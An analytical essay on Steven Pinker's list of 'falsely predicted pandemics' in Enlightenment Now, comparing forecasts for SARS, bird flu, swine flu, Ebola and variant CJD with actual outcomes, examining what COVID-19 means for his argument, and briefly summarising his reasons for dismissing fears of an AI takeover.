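# Steven Pinker's argument from pandemics that fell short of forecasts

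## What Pinker argued, and where AI comes into it

Steven Pinker is a Harvard psychologist who writes for general readers about language, the mind and the long decline of violence. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he presented data to show that human health, wealth, knowledge and safety have improved. In a chapter on threats to civilisation, he listed several disease outbreaks, including SARS, bird flu, swine flu and Ebola, as "falsely predicted pandemics", and took them as a sign that people overestimate the odds of catastrophe. Two years later, COVID-19 spread across the world and killed millions. In the same chapter, he argued against fearing a takeover by artificial intelligence, so readers who think the pandemic undermined his argument about disease have reason to ask whether it also weakens his argument about AI.

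In chapter 19, "Existential Threats", Pinker answers an objection he expects from pessimists, that life may have got better but humanity is heading for disaster. He calls this way of thinking catastrophism, and his first example is *Our Final Hour*, a 2003 book by the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Pinker regards climate change and nuclear war as real, unsolved dangers, but he argues on pages 291 and 292 that false alarms do harm of their own. He writes that fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. He adds that people can worry about only so much, and that those who think humanity is doomed may stop trying to save it.

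### The passage on outbreaks

Pinker brings up pandemics while discussing terrorists. From page 300 onwards, he asks whether one person or a small group could soon use technology to kill on a vast scale. He argues that few people want to commit mass murder, few of those could build an effective weapon, and fewer still could get it past the police and the security services. He turns to germs on page 306.

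Pinker writes that biological weapons are poorly suited to terrorism because they can infect the side that uses them, and because terrorists want a spectacle and nobody can control an outbreak well enough to stage one. He also argues that a germ that is both very deadly and very contagious is hard to obtain, since the two properties trade off in nature and genetic engineers do not know how to combine them. He counts one successful bioterror attack, in which a religious cult put salmonella in salad in an Oregon town in 1984 and killed no one, and one killing spree, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

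On page 307 he adds that progress in biology helps the defenders too. His example is the Ebola vaccine, which researchers developed late in the epidemic of 2014 and 2015, after public health workers had held the toll to about twelve thousand deaths "rather than the millions that the media had foreseen". He writes that Ebola thus joined Lassa fever, hantavirus, SARS, mad cow disease, bird flu and swine flu on the list of falsely predicted pandemics. He says some of these diseases could never have become pandemics, because people catch them from animals or food and do not pass them on in a growing chain, and that doctors and health officials stopped the others. He closes by blaming journalistic habits and two mental biases for making a man-made plague seem more likely than it is, and mentions that he has bet against Rees on the point.

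Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Germs make poor weapons for terrorists, who can neither aim them nor control them.
2. The germ that would serve a terrorist best, swift, lethal and highly contagious, is very hard to breed or build.
3. Advances in biology strengthen the defence as well as the attack, and the defenders are more numerous.
4. People have predicted pandemics many times and been wrong, either because the disease could not spread widely between people or because someone stopped it.
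5. News coverage and ordinary mental biases push people's estimates of such dangers upwards.
6. Therefore the chance of a catastrophic biological attack, though above zero, is lower than the alarm suggests.

Pinker uses the failed predictions about Ebola first as proof that defences work and then, a sentence later, as proof that forecasters exaggerate. These uses do not fit together well, because if health workers prevented a disaster, a person who warned of disaster without their work made no mistake. The "millions" are an example. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected up to 1.4 million infections without effective containment, and the Columbia Journalism Review described how the number then spread quickly through the news, in some headlines without that condition. Pinker's criticism of the media is fair, but it does not show that the modellers were wrong.

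### Where the list came from

The endnotes to the passage, numbers 57 to 65, cover forecasts less thoroughly than terrorism. For the false predictions, Pinker cites four popular works in note 64: a book by the Swedish writer Johan Norberg, a book and a magazine article by the British science writer Matt Ridley, and a *New York Times* piece by David Bornstein and Tina Rosenberg on cynicism in journalism. He cites no forecast by a health agency and no study of how accurate such forecasts have been, so readers have to consult the popular accounts to find out who predicted what.

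Ridley does name forecasters in his 2012 article for *Wired*, *A history of failed predictions of doom*. He covered five of the seven diseases on Pinker's list, leaving out Lassa fever and hantavirus, and compared quoted warnings with later death counts. His forecasters include the World Health Organization, a pathologist, and the television host Oprah Winfrey, who in 1987 repeated a claim that one in five heterosexuals could be dead of AIDS within three years. Averaging over such a mixed group tells us little about epidemiologists. Ridley also granted that AIDS was "rightly" a cause of alarm and that HIV did go pandemic, which Pinker's list leaves out. But he went further than Pinker would by concluding that a new global pandemic was becoming less likely.

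Elsewhere Ridley argued that hardly anyone gains by saying an outbreak may turn out mild, because journalists want headlines, scientists want funds, vaccine makers want contracts and politicians want to avoid blame. In another post he praised a chart by the designer David McCandless that plotted media mentions of swine flu, bird flu and the Y2K computer bug together, as the same kind of false alarm. People were grouping disease with Y2K well before Pinker's book.

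The American science writer Wendy Orent had made the argument earlier still, and more boldly. In February 2005, the Los Angeles Times published her article on bird flu, *‘Chicken Flu’ Is No Big Peril*, which argued that influenza would not evolve into a mass killer without conditions like those in the trenches of the First World War. In The New Republic's *Chicken Little*, she complained that experts, science writers and officials were repeating the panics over swine flu, Ebola and SARS, and that fear "brings grant money". She wrote that a lethal, easily transmitted, world-destroying flu "cannot happen". Others joined in, and the Washington Examiner's *Fuss and Feathers* attacked a headline about a United Nations warning of 150 million deaths, arguing that hysteria never helps.

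Orent drew her biology from Paul Ewald, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Louisville. Ewald (2006) made the case himself in *Enlisting Darwin in the bird flu debate*, accusing most experts of treating mutation as though it were the whole of evolution. Pinker also relies on Ewald, who appears in five of the passage's nine endnotes, once as the author of a personal message. Other scientists had disputed this reasoning long before Pinker used it, but he does not mention any such dispute in the passage. Mike the Mad Biologist (2006), in *Evolution, Tradeoffs, Ignoring Biology, and Influenza*, called Orent's position "faith-based virology" and pointed readers to a rebuttal of her by the biologist Carl Bergstrom and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch.

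Orent's later articles show how easily a writer can overplay a record of false alarms. In April 2009, as swine flu spread, Orent assured readers in *Nothing to sneeze at* that "We are not facing a pandemic", reserving the word for wholly new viruses. Five years later, in *Pushing aside those merchants of gloom*, she described the 2009 outbreak as a real pandemic, though not a very deadly one. She also wrote there that predictions of lethal pandemics had "always been wrong" since 1976, and urged people to stop listening to the doomsayers.

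A blogger at Econlib (2018) drew the milder lesson that people should bet money on their fears. In 2014 he offered a $100 bet that fewer than 300 people would die of Ebola in the fifty US states by the start of 2018, and he won. The bet did not test the forecasts for West Africa, where the epidemic was.

### How strong a claim

The modest form of Pinker's general point is that readers should discount alarming forecasts, because the people who make and relay them tend to overestimate the risk. The strong form is that such forecasts are evidence only of that bias, so readers may ignore them. Orent's advice in 2014 amounts to the strong form. Pinker's words on page 307 support only the modest one, because saying that biases "inflate the odds" implies that there are real odds to inflate.

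He comes closest to the strong form on page 311, in a passage about nuclear terrorism. The political scientist John Mueller had collected more than seventy failed predictions, many of nuclear attacks, and Pinker infers from their "sheer number" that "prognosticators are biased toward scaring people". Even there he admits that a forecast that gave an event only a probability isn't refuted when the event doesn't occur. He never says how much to discount frightening forecasts. His argument is compatible with halving an estimate or dividing it by a thousand, and a health minister would prepare quite differently in each case.

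He also made several concessions that his critics tend to pass over. On page 301 he wrote that the probability of a catastrophe "will never be zero", and he called for more investment against disease outbreaks and for larger international networks to detect and contain them before they become pandemics. On page 307, in the paragraph just before the list, he quoted a warning about natural pandemics from the biotechnology expert Robert Carlson, who doubted that anyone could easily build a flu virus but said that he was "much more worried about what Mother Nature is throwing at us".

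Pinker also granted, on page 306, that whether an outbreak dies out or spreads depends on network dynamics that "even the best epidemiologists cannot predict". This weakens his argument, because if nobody can tell in advance which outbreaks will spread, even a competent, unbiased forecaster will warn about many that die out. To show bias, Pinker would have needed to compare the probabilities that forecasters gave with how often the events happened.

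### Biased forecasters, Y2K and AI

The chapter connects disease to AI through a claim about the people who make forecasts. On pages 292 and 293, Pinker argues that nobody can calculate the probability of a very rare event in a complex system, because we cannot rerun history and count the outcomes. A figure such as one in a thousand therefore reflects how confident the assessor feels. This is as true of reassuring figures as of frightening ones, so Pinker relies on a separate argument, from chapter 4, that three pressures push the figures up.

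Availability bias is the first of these. People judge an event likely when examples come easily to mind. Pinker reports on page 42 that they therefore rank tornadoes above asthma as a cause of death, although asthma kills some eighty times as many Americans. Imagined examples can have the same effect, so a vivid plot about robots may feel as probable as a real hazard. Negativity bias leads people to give bad news and bad prospects more weight than good ones, and Pinker cites findings that people dread losses more than they look forward to gains. The last is a social pressure that he calls the gravitas market. He writes on pages 48 and 49 that pessimists enjoy a reputation for seriousness, and he mentions experiments in which readers rated a critic who panned a book as more competent than one who praised it.

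Most of this evidence concerns the general public, newspapers and reviewers. To extend it to specialists, Pinker needs cases in which they succumbed too. The one he tells at length, on pages 293 and 294, is the Y2K bug. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits. As 2000 approached, computer scientists warned that old programs would read "00" as 1900 and fail, and the predictions grew to include plane crashes and reactor meltdowns. Governments and companies spent about a hundred billion dollars on repairs, and almost nothing happened on 1 January 2000.

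An obvious objection is that the Y2K repairs worked. Pinker likens the programmers who took credit to a man selling elephant repellent, and replies that many countries and small businesses had made no preparations and had no trouble either. Comparing those who prepared with those who did not is the right kind of evidence, but he names no countries, and places that skipped the repairs may also have depended less on old software. He has no such comparison for the outbreaks, and he says himself that medical and public health measures stopped some of them. He also says that Y2K does not prove every warning false, but that it "reminds us that we are vulnerable to techno-apocalyptic delusions".

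Two pages later he calls the fear that AI will subjugate humanity "a 21st-century version of the Y2K bug". He gives his reasons for doubting it on pages 296 to 300, none of which involves disease. He argues that intelligence is the ability to reach goals and does not bring with it a wish to dominate, which humans have because natural selection is competitive. He also argues that intelligence is not a single substance that a machine could accumulate without limit, that knowledge comes from slow testing against the world, and that an AI would be powerless without human cooperation. He finds it absurd that engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful system would give it control of the planet without testing it, or that such a brilliant system would misread a simple instruction. He knew of no project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a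 person's, and cited a 2014 poll in which 8 percent of the most-cited AI researchers feared an existential catastrophe.

The soundness of these arguments does not depend on whether the pandemic forecasts on his list came true. When Pinker adapted the chapter for *The Globe and Mail* in 2018, he kept Y2K and AI and left out the outbreaks. The record of failed alarms plays a supporting role by making readers more willing to believe that clever people who predict disaster are biased.

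Pinker kept to the same division afterwards. In *Enlightenment Wars*, in January 2019, he called the general AI that will displace humans "a sci-fi fantasy", and in a separate answer he named epidemics, with wars and disasters, as rare events that journalists report while ignoring everyday health and safety. In June 2020, with COVID-19 already spreading, the Future of Life Institute published a conversation between him and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Pinker had named the institute in the chapter as one of the organisations searching for new existential threats. Asked about existential risk from AI, he repeated his reasons from the book and cited fears of nuclear power and genetically modified crops as examples of fear that does harm. In endnote 20 of the book he had counted Russell among the experts who publicly doubted the AI threat, but in the conversation Russell defended the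 people who worry about it and compared them to a nuclear engineer who finds a design flaw and wants to fix it.

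## How the outbreaks compared with the forecasts

The warnings about the diseases on Pinker's list were of different kinds. A forecast describes what its author expects to happen, ideally with a probability. A scenario describes what would happen under certain conditions, such as no further effort to control the disease. Governments also plan for a reasonable worst case, which is severe and plausible but not what they consider most likely. A low death toll is evidence against a forecast of a high one, but it is evidence against a scenario only if the scenario's conditions held. Planners expect most outbreaks to be less severe than the reasonable worst case.

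### SARS

SARS is a severe pneumonia that began to spread in southern China in November 2002. According to the CDC, the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on 5 July 2003 that all known spread between people had stopped. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases* (2015) gives a final count of 8,096 cases and 774 deaths. Pinker gives no official forecast to compare with that toll.

SARS could have spread further. Early in the outbreak each patient infected about three others on average, enough to keep an epidemic growing. But patients rarely infected anyone before they felt ill, and they were most infectious in about the second week of illness, when many were already in hospital. Health workers could therefore stop the disease from spreading by finding and isolating the sick. The same timing made hospitals dangerous. WHO counted 1,706 infected health workers, about a fifth of all cases,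 and in Canada and Singapore the share was above 40 percent. The United States had 27 cases, all imported, and no deaths. In *The Pandemic Century*, the medical historian Honigsbaum (2019) credits laboratory detective work and cooperation between scientists with averting a pandemic, and calls it "a close call".

### Bird flu and the pandemic of 2009

The best-known figure for bird flu deaths comes from David Nabarro, a British public health expert whom the United Nations put in charge of its H5N1 response on 29 September 2005. According to CIDRAP (2005), the news service of an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, he was nearly certain that a pandemic would start soon and said that, if it did, it could kill between 5 million and 150 million people. ABC News' *How Many People Could Bird Flu Kill?* quoted him as saying he was not "at liberty to give you a prediction on numbers".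 In the same article, Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had helped to rebut Wendy Orent, pointed out that the virus would have to change before it could cause a pandemic.

WHO distanced itself from the figure of 150 million deaths the next day. Its spokesman called 2 to 7.4 million deaths a reasonable working forecast, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, though WHO also conceded that all such forecasts were guesswork. The Independent noted that the spokesman did not call the higher figure wrong, and that scientists' estimates ranged from under 2 million to 360 million.

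H5N1 has not caused a pandemic in the two decades since. By August 2025 WHO had counted 990 human cases since 2003, 475 of them fatal. By then the virus had infected dairy cattle and farm workers in the United States, but it had not spread steadily from person to person.

Nabarro's forecast, however, allowed for other viruses. Early in 2006 he said that the pandemic "might be due to H5N1 or to some other influenza virus", as UN News reported in *As wild fowl spread avian flu over continents*. Honigsbaum writes that experts were watching bird flu in Southeast Asia, and that nobody had anticipated the new swine flu virus that appeared in Mexico in 2009. This strain of H1N1 spread around the world within weeks, and WHO declared a pandemic that June. Swine flu therefore does not belong on a list of falsely predicted pandemics, because the pandemic did happen, although the forecast of its severity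 was wrong.

In August 2009 President Obama's science advisers described a plausible scenario in which swine flu would kill between 30,000 and 90,000 Americans. The CDC later put the number at about 12,500. British officials had published a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths in July, assuming that 30 percent of the population would fall ill and 0.35 percent of those would die. They cut the figure to 19,000 in September and to 1,000 in October, and an official review later counted 457 deaths.

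Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 swine flu deaths worldwide, but a team led by the CDC estimated in 2012 that the true toll was about 284,000, with a range from 152,000 to 575,000. Honigsbaum writes that swine flu killed fewer people worldwide than ordinary flu kills in the United States and Britain in most years. This is true of the confirmed deaths but not of the 2012 estimate.

Control measures explain little of the shortfall, since most of the vaccine reached Americans after the autumn wave had peaked. The virus was milder than officials had feared, and many older people, whom flu usually hits hardest, had some immunity from exposure to related strains earlier in life. CIDRAP's *Scale of flu pandemic not predictable, WHO says* includes WHO's statement that 2 to 7 million people would die "even in the best case scenarios of the next pandemic". That statement looks plainly wrong in hindsight,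 since the next pandemic killed far fewer than 2 million.

### The Ebola projection

The figure of 1.4 million Ebola cases comes from *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, which the CDC published in September 2014. Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are sick or have died of it, so families catch it while nursing patients and washing the dead. The CDC's spreadsheet model moved people day by day from susceptible to incubating, infectious and finally recovered or dead. It divided patients into those in hospitals or treatment units, those at home with precautions such as safe burial, and those at home with no effective isolation. Each group had its own risk of infecting others, so the epidemic grew or shrank as patients moved between groups.

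The team fitted the model to reports up to late August, when Liberia and Sierra Leone had about 2,900 cases between them. They projected that if nothing changed, there would be 8,000 cases by 30 September and 550,000 by 20 January 2015. The team also thought that the official count included only two in five cases, and multiplying by 2.5 to correct for this raised the projections to 21,000 and 1.4 million.

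Steady doubling explains how the projection rose from thousands of cases to hundreds of thousands. Reported cases in the two countries were doubling about every 20 days. The 112 days between the two dates allow 5.6 doublings, a roughly 48-fold increase, which would turn 8,000 cases into about 390,000. The model's figure of 550,000 implies a doubling about every 18 days, which is plausible because Liberia had most of the cases and was doubling every 15 to 20 days. Doubling every 30 days would give only about 106,000. The result depends almost entirely on growth continuing at the August rate for nearly five months, and Meltzer and colleagues suggested that it might be better to limit such projections to about three.

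They also modelled what would happen if people acted. In one scenario, the share of patients in treatment units or in safer conditions at home rose to 70 percent by late December, and the epidemic was almost over by 20 January. In another, new cases peaked at 1,335 a day if the expansion of treatment units began on 23 September, 4,178 if it began a month later, and 10,184 if it began two months later. Each month's delay would roughly triple the peak.

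The paper's summary called the higher projections "very unlikely" once control measures took hold. The CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) said the agency could not guarantee the estimates' accuracy and described them as "a warning and a call to action". Infection Control Today carried a statement from the time of release saying that the numbers left out the American relief effort and did not reflect current conditions. It was therefore inaccurate to report 1.4 million cases as the CDC's expectation.

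WHO (2016) put the final count at 28,616 cases and 11,310 deaths. The fair comparison for the case count is the projection of 550,000, since both figures are for reported cases. The WHO count is about 5 percent of that projection, even though the count also includes Guinea and more than another year of the epidemic.

### Why Ebola fell so far short

Aid workers and governments isolated patients, frightened communities changed their habits, and the model may have been too pessimistic from the start. Researchers have tried to work out how much each mattered.

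CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) attributed the improvement largely to treatment units, better isolation at home and safe burials. The original model had projected about 23,000 reported cases in Liberia by 31 October 2014, but the actual count was 6,525. In *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, Washington and Meltzer (2015) estimated that isolating patients in treatment units or safer community settings had prevented 9,097 cases there since 23 September. That accounts for about 55 percent of the gap and leaves some 7,400 projected cases that isolation during those weeks does not explain. This split is rough because the two researchers, both at the CDC, used the agency's own model again, and their category of safer community settings included families who had changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead.

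In *Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone*, Kucharski, Camacho and colleagues used a different model, which allowed infection in the community to fall for reasons unrelated to hospital beds. They estimated that the extra beds alone prevented about 56,600 cases and around 40,000 deaths up to February 2015. The estimate of cases prevented fell to 29,200 if health workers had detected 40 percent of cases instead of the assumed 60 percent, and rose to 148,000 if they had detected 80 percent. The team could have produced a far larger number by assuming that the virus would otherwise have kept spreading at its early rate, but chose not to because people in earlier Ebola outbreaks had changed their behaviour without outside help.

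In Lofa County, Liberia, treatment capacity grew and people's behaviour changed at almost the same time. The local treatment centre expanded from 10 beds to about 100 by mid-August 2014. Funk, Ciglenecki and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes*, estimated that patients became about twice as likely to seek care over the course of the outbreak, and that much of this change came before the main health education campaign. Their central estimate was that the county would have had 4.7 times as many cases with only 10 beds, but the plausible range was 1.1 to 59 times. They concluded that nobody could establish the reasons for the decline with certainty. For the country as a whole, *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* lists six factors, among them government leadership, foreign help and communities' own efforts, and does not call any of them decisive.

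There is also good evidence that the models overshot. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 studies and found that 18 of 22 models that assumed no further action had predicted too many cases. Some of that excess is unsurprising, because people did act. But errors grew with each extra week of the forecast, and they were about 90 percent smaller in models that included some slowing of growth. The CDC model was likewise within 10 percent of the reported figures about two weeks ahead but failed over several months.

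Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017), in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, explain why forecasts needed to allow for slowing growth. Ebola spreads mostly within families, and it soon runs out of people to infect in a household. In individual districts, growth slowed after a few rounds of infection. This slowdown didn't show in national totals, because the virus was reaching new districts as it faded in old ones. In the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, growth was already slower than steady doubling before any large-scale help arrived. Detailed local figures became public only in November 2014, too late for the September projections.

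Uneven risk probably played a smaller part. In *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity*, Uekermann, Simonsen and Sneppen (2019) tested whether the epidemic could have ended because it ran out of people to infect in a small, highly exposed group, such as nurses. This explanation fit the data only if that group faced more than a thousand times the ordinary risk, but health workers faced about a hundred times. The researchers thought it more likely that people grew cautious once Ebola reached their community. They also cite a projection that a single Liberian county would have at least 40,000 cases, even with a much stronger response. The whole epidemic produced fewer than 30,000 cases in three countries, so the projection was too high even allowing for the stronger response that came.

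The vaccine that Pinker mentions came too late to account for the shortfall, because its trial began in March 2015, when the epidemic was already in decline. *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease* (Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues, 2017) reports the trial, which took place in Guinea and later Sierra Leone. The contacts of each new patient, and the contacts of those contacts, were vaccinated either at once or after 21 days. From the tenth day onwards, there were no cases among those vaccinated at once and 16 in the delayed groups, an efficacy of 100 percent (95 percent confidence interval 68.9 to 100).

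The response very probably spared tens of thousands of people from infection. It is much harder to believe that inaction would have led to half a million reported cases by January, because local outbreaks were slowing for reasons that the CDC model left out.

### The lesser cases and the missing one

The remaining three diseases fit Pinker's point that some infections do not spread widely between people. People catch Lassa fever mainly from rats in West Africa, and hantaviruses from the droppings and urine of rodents. Lassa can also pass between people, mostly in hospitals, as can one South American strain of hantavirus. Mad cow disease reached people through beef and caused a fatal brain disease, variant CJD. In 2000 the epidemiologist Azra Ghani and colleagues forecast that variant CJD could eventually kill between 63 and 136,000 people in Britain. The total so far is 178, near the bottom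 of that range.

HIV/AIDS, which is missing from Pinker's list, has killed more than 40 million people. Honigsbaum writes that it took the medical world by surprise, and Uekermann and colleagues note that modellers later overestimated its growth, so experts both underestimated and overestimated the same disease. A list of predictions that failed to come true is a poor guide to whether experts exaggerate overall, because it leaves out pandemics that nobody predicted.

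Experts also both underestimated and overestimated Ebola. *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (Honigsbaum, 2017) describes how specialists played down the outbreak in spring 2014. One CDC expert came home from Guinea in May believing cases had peaked. David Heymann, a veteran of earlier outbreaks, argued that Ebola was "too virulent to sustain its transmission". Pinker relies on a similar trade-off between deadliness and contagion. WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August. Honigsbaum attributes part of the delay to the outbreak grading system WHO had adopted after the "false alarm" of swine flu.

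### Sorting the cases

| Outbreak | Published figure | Kind of statement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | None cited by Pinker | None to test | 774 deaths |
| Bird flu (H5N1) | 5 to 150 million deaths | Range if a pandemic began | 475 deaths by August 2025, no pandemic |
| Swine flu, United States | 30,000 to 90,000 deaths | Scenario | About 12,500 deaths |
| Swine flu, Britain | 65,000 deaths | Reasonable worst case | 457 deaths |
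| Ebola | 550,000 reported cases by January 2015 | Scenario without further action | 28,616 cases in total |
| Variant CJD, Britain | 63 to 136,000 deaths | Forecast range | 178 deaths |

Few of these cases involve a forecast that was simply wrong. Those that do include WHO's minimum of 2 million deaths in the next flu pandemic, the best case of 40,000 for a single Liberian county, and the reassuring views of Ebola in spring 2014. The 1.4 million Ebola cases and the top of Nabarro's range are better described as misreported scenarios.

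SARS is the clearest example of an outbreak that people averted, and Ebola is a partial one. Ebola may also have involved a self-defeating forecast, or preparedness paradox, in which a warning fails to come true because people act on it. Chowell and colleagues think the dire early estimates probably set off the strong international response.

Claims that a response prevented a larger epidemic are hard to prove, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. They are also convenient for anyone whose warning failed, as Pinker's joke about elephant repellent implies. The best available test is to check whether infections fell where and when help arrived. In Sierra Leone, Kucharski and colleagues could tell whether the beds had made a difference in some districts, including the one around the capital, but not in Kenema, where case numbers swung too widely from week to week.

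## What COVID-19 did to the argument

COVID-19 killed some fifty times as many people in 2020 and 2021 as all the outbreaks on Pinker's list combined. SARS, bird flu, swine flu, Ebola and variant CJD had together killed about 300,000 people, even on the high estimate for swine flu. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic (range 13.3 to 16.6 million). Governments had reported only 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths for those years, but the WHO estimate also includes people who died of the disease without being tested and people who died because hospitals were full. In 2024 the Global Burden of Disease project, an international effort to count deaths and illness, put the total for the two years at 15.9 million.

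### The critics' case

Pinker never said that there would be no more pandemics. The more serious criticism is that he concluded from the earlier alarms that people exaggerate such dangers. Anyone who applied that lesson in January 2020 would have discounted the warnings from Wuhan. They would also have misunderstood SARS. A close relative of the COVID-19 virus caused it, and health workers could contain it because patients rarely infected anyone before they felt ill. Dismissing SARS as a false prediction made it a reason to relax, but seen as a narrow escape, it was a reason to fear the next coronavirus, which might spread earlier in the illness.

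The historian Niall Ferguson called Pinker complacent in the *Times Literary Supplement*, quoting the line "Disease outbreaks don't become pandemics" from the book. Read alone, the line sounds like a promise that they never will, but on page 301 Pinker asks for international networks to contain outbreaks before they become pandemics. In the newspaper version of the chapter, he had also written that a judicious look at threats was "not a call to complacency but the opposite". Ferguson could have found some support in chapter 20, where Pinker says that many infectious diseases are "slated for the past tense". That forecast concerns diseases doctors already know how to eliminate, so a new virus does not refute it. But a reader could finish the chapter with little sense that new diseases keep appearing.

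Ian Goldin, an economist at the Oxford Martin School, had raised the problem before the pandemic. In a review of the book, he wrote that Pinker underestimated the risks of a closely connected world, including pandemics. But he was persuaded by Pinker's case for spending little thought and political effort on remote risks, such as an existential threat from AI.

Marian Tupy, an ally of Pinker's who edits the website HumanProgress, also read the old alarms differently. Interviewing Pinker about three months into the pandemic, he remarked that after bird flu and SARS "we should have known that it was coming". In *Unheeded prophecies*, a 2021 review of books by Ferguson and the journalist Michael Lewis, Benjamin Huf similarly wrote that virologists had said for decades that crowded cities, contact with animals and global travel would help deadly germs to spread.

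Those virologists were right about the kind of danger, though many had expected a different virus. Robin Marantz Henig (2020), in *Why weren't we ready for this virus?*, recalls that when she toured with a book on emerging viruses in the 1990s, most of her expert sources thought the next pandemic would be influenza. COVID-19 shows that these experts' advice to prepare was sound, but not that they were good forecasters, because a warning with no date or probability can hardly turn out false.

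### Whether false alarms bred complacency

On 15 February 2020, when the virus had already spread outside China, Julie Sunderland, a former director of the Gates Foundation's investment fund, compared it to earlier outbreaks that had fallen short of forecasts. She wrote in the Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Pandemic panics* (2020) that humanity succumbs to "mass hysteria" every few years, and named SARS, H1N1, Ebola, MERS, Zika "and now the coronavirus". She noted that SARS had cost an estimated $40 billion in lost economic activity despite its low death toll.

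In the rest of her column, Sunderland urged governments to fund vaccine research as they fund weapons, called RNA vaccines promising, and complained that the Trump administration had closed the White House unit that coordinated responses to pandemics. She wrote that a truly lethal pathogen was only a matter of time. Although she misjudged COVID-19 by likening it to earlier outbreaks, she was right about how to prepare for the next outbreak.

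Henig thinks the earlier outbreaks dulled people's fears. SARS stayed mostly in Asia, MERS (a coronavirus that people catch from camels) in the Middle East, and Ebola in West Africa. As Americans watched themselves "dodge a bullet" again and again, she writes, they blamed other countries' outbreaks on habits they did not share, such as riding camels or handling live bats. Orent had used the same history in a 2014 article to argue against worrying, and she listed "Sars or Mers coronavirus" among the pandemics that doomsayers kept promising.

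These are writers' impressions, and none of them measured whether past alarms had changed what governments did. WHO's delay over Ebola is better evidence, because Honigsbaum traced it in part to changes WHO had made after swine flu. But false alarms can also make governments quicker to act. Taiwan and Hong Kong, which had suffered from SARS, and South Korea, which had a frightening MERS outbreak in 2015, all moved quickly against COVID-19. Perhaps an outbreak that falls short of forecasts makes people complacent mainly when it happens somewhere else. The charge against Pinker is that he repeated a common mistake. It would be unfair to blame him for the lack of preparation, since there is no sign that his paragraph influenced any government.

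### Pinker's replies

Pinker told Tupy that progress "certainly doesn't mean that bad things can never happen". In his view, people are born poor, ignorant and exposed to germs, and they make progress only by solving these problems one at a time. He conceded that the world "ought to have been better prepared", with early warning systems, the capacity to make vaccines and drugs quickly, and plans for testing, tracing and quarantine. He blamed misplaced worry more than complacency. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States had created a new government department to counter terrorism, which kills few people outside war zones, while neglecting pandemics, which could kill very many.

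Pinker's wish that people worry less about terrorism and more about pandemics fits his argument in the book that people can worry about only so much. It fits less well with his list of outbreaks, which offers pandemics as examples of needless worry. To show Tupy that the danger was real, Pinker cited the Spanish flu and HIV/AIDS, and HIV/AIDS is the pandemic he had left out of his list.

He also said that the world needed something like a fire department for pandemics. Fire crews spend most of their time waiting, he told Tupy, and nobody objects. The comparison is a good one, but it counts against the way he had used the list, since people don't treat a year with few fires as evidence that warnings about fire were wrong.

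In *Steven Pinker interview*, the journalist George Eaton (2020) asked Pinker in July 2020 whether it was still true that there had never been a better time to be alive. Pinker said no, because people had been better off a few months earlier. He expected COVID-19 to kill fewer people than the Spanish flu, and probably fewer than HIV/AIDS, if vaccines and treatments arrived. He was right, according to estimates for 2020 and 2021. Eaton also asked which risks deserved more attention, and Pinker named cyber sabotage, climate change and several possible wars, but did not mention AI.

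In a March 2021 talk, covered by *Scientific American* in *A Pep Talk from Steven Pinker*, Pinker showed a graph of life expectancy in rich countries over the twentieth century. The deepest fall came from the influenza of 1918 and 1919, not from either world war. He argued that life expectancy soon recovered and would do so again. But the graph also suggests that a pandemic was the worst single blow to health in those countries in a hundred years, which is a strong reason to take pandemic forecasts seriously.

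That September, in *Steven Pinker Thinks Your Sense of Imminent Doom Is Wrong*, David Marchese (2021) asked whether the pandemic, the climate crisis and rising authoritarianism were signs that the world was going to hell. Pinker replied that randomly timed events will sometimes cluster, so several crises at once do not mean that people are doomed. That is a fair answer to Marchese, but it does not help anyone decide how much to discount the next disease warning.

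The economist Angus Deaton, by contrast, became less confident about progress. He had written in his book on the subject that life was better than at any time in history. In December 2023 he thought that this was probably no longer true, even for the typical person, and pandemics were among his reasons for doubting that the gains were secure (Deaton, 2023).

### How far the vaccines support him

Pinker had argued in 2018 that advances in biology help defenders as well as attackers. Scientists in China published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine against it that December. A team at Imperial College London later estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in their first year of use, or 19.8 million if the model was fitted to excess deaths. In 2025, John Ioannidis and colleagues put the figure much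 lower, at about 2.5 million deaths prevented between 2020 and 2024, though even that would be a major success for the defenders.

But the vaccines came after the other defences had failed. Finding and isolating the sick, which had stopped SARS and helped to end the Ebola epidemic, failed against COVID-19 in most countries. By the end of 2020, when few people had received a vaccine, governments had confirmed almost two million deaths. Vaccines also reached poor countries late. The record supports Pinker's claim that biology can limit a disaster, but offers little evidence that the defenders will prevent one.

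People who defend against pandemics may also add to the danger. Some laboratories do gain-of-function research, which alters viruses to make them spread more easily or cause worse disease, partly so that vaccine makers can prepare for natural mutations. If COVID-19 escaped from such a project, people working on defence caused the pandemic that other defenders helped to control.

### Deadliness and contagion

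Pinker's case that a superbug is hard to make rests partly on a trade-off between deadliness and contagion that he took from Paul Ewald. A germ that quickly kills or immobilises its host has less time to spread to another. In Ewald's theory, how deadly a germ becomes depends on how it spreads. A cold virus relies on its host moving around, but mosquitoes can carry malaria from a bedridden patient.

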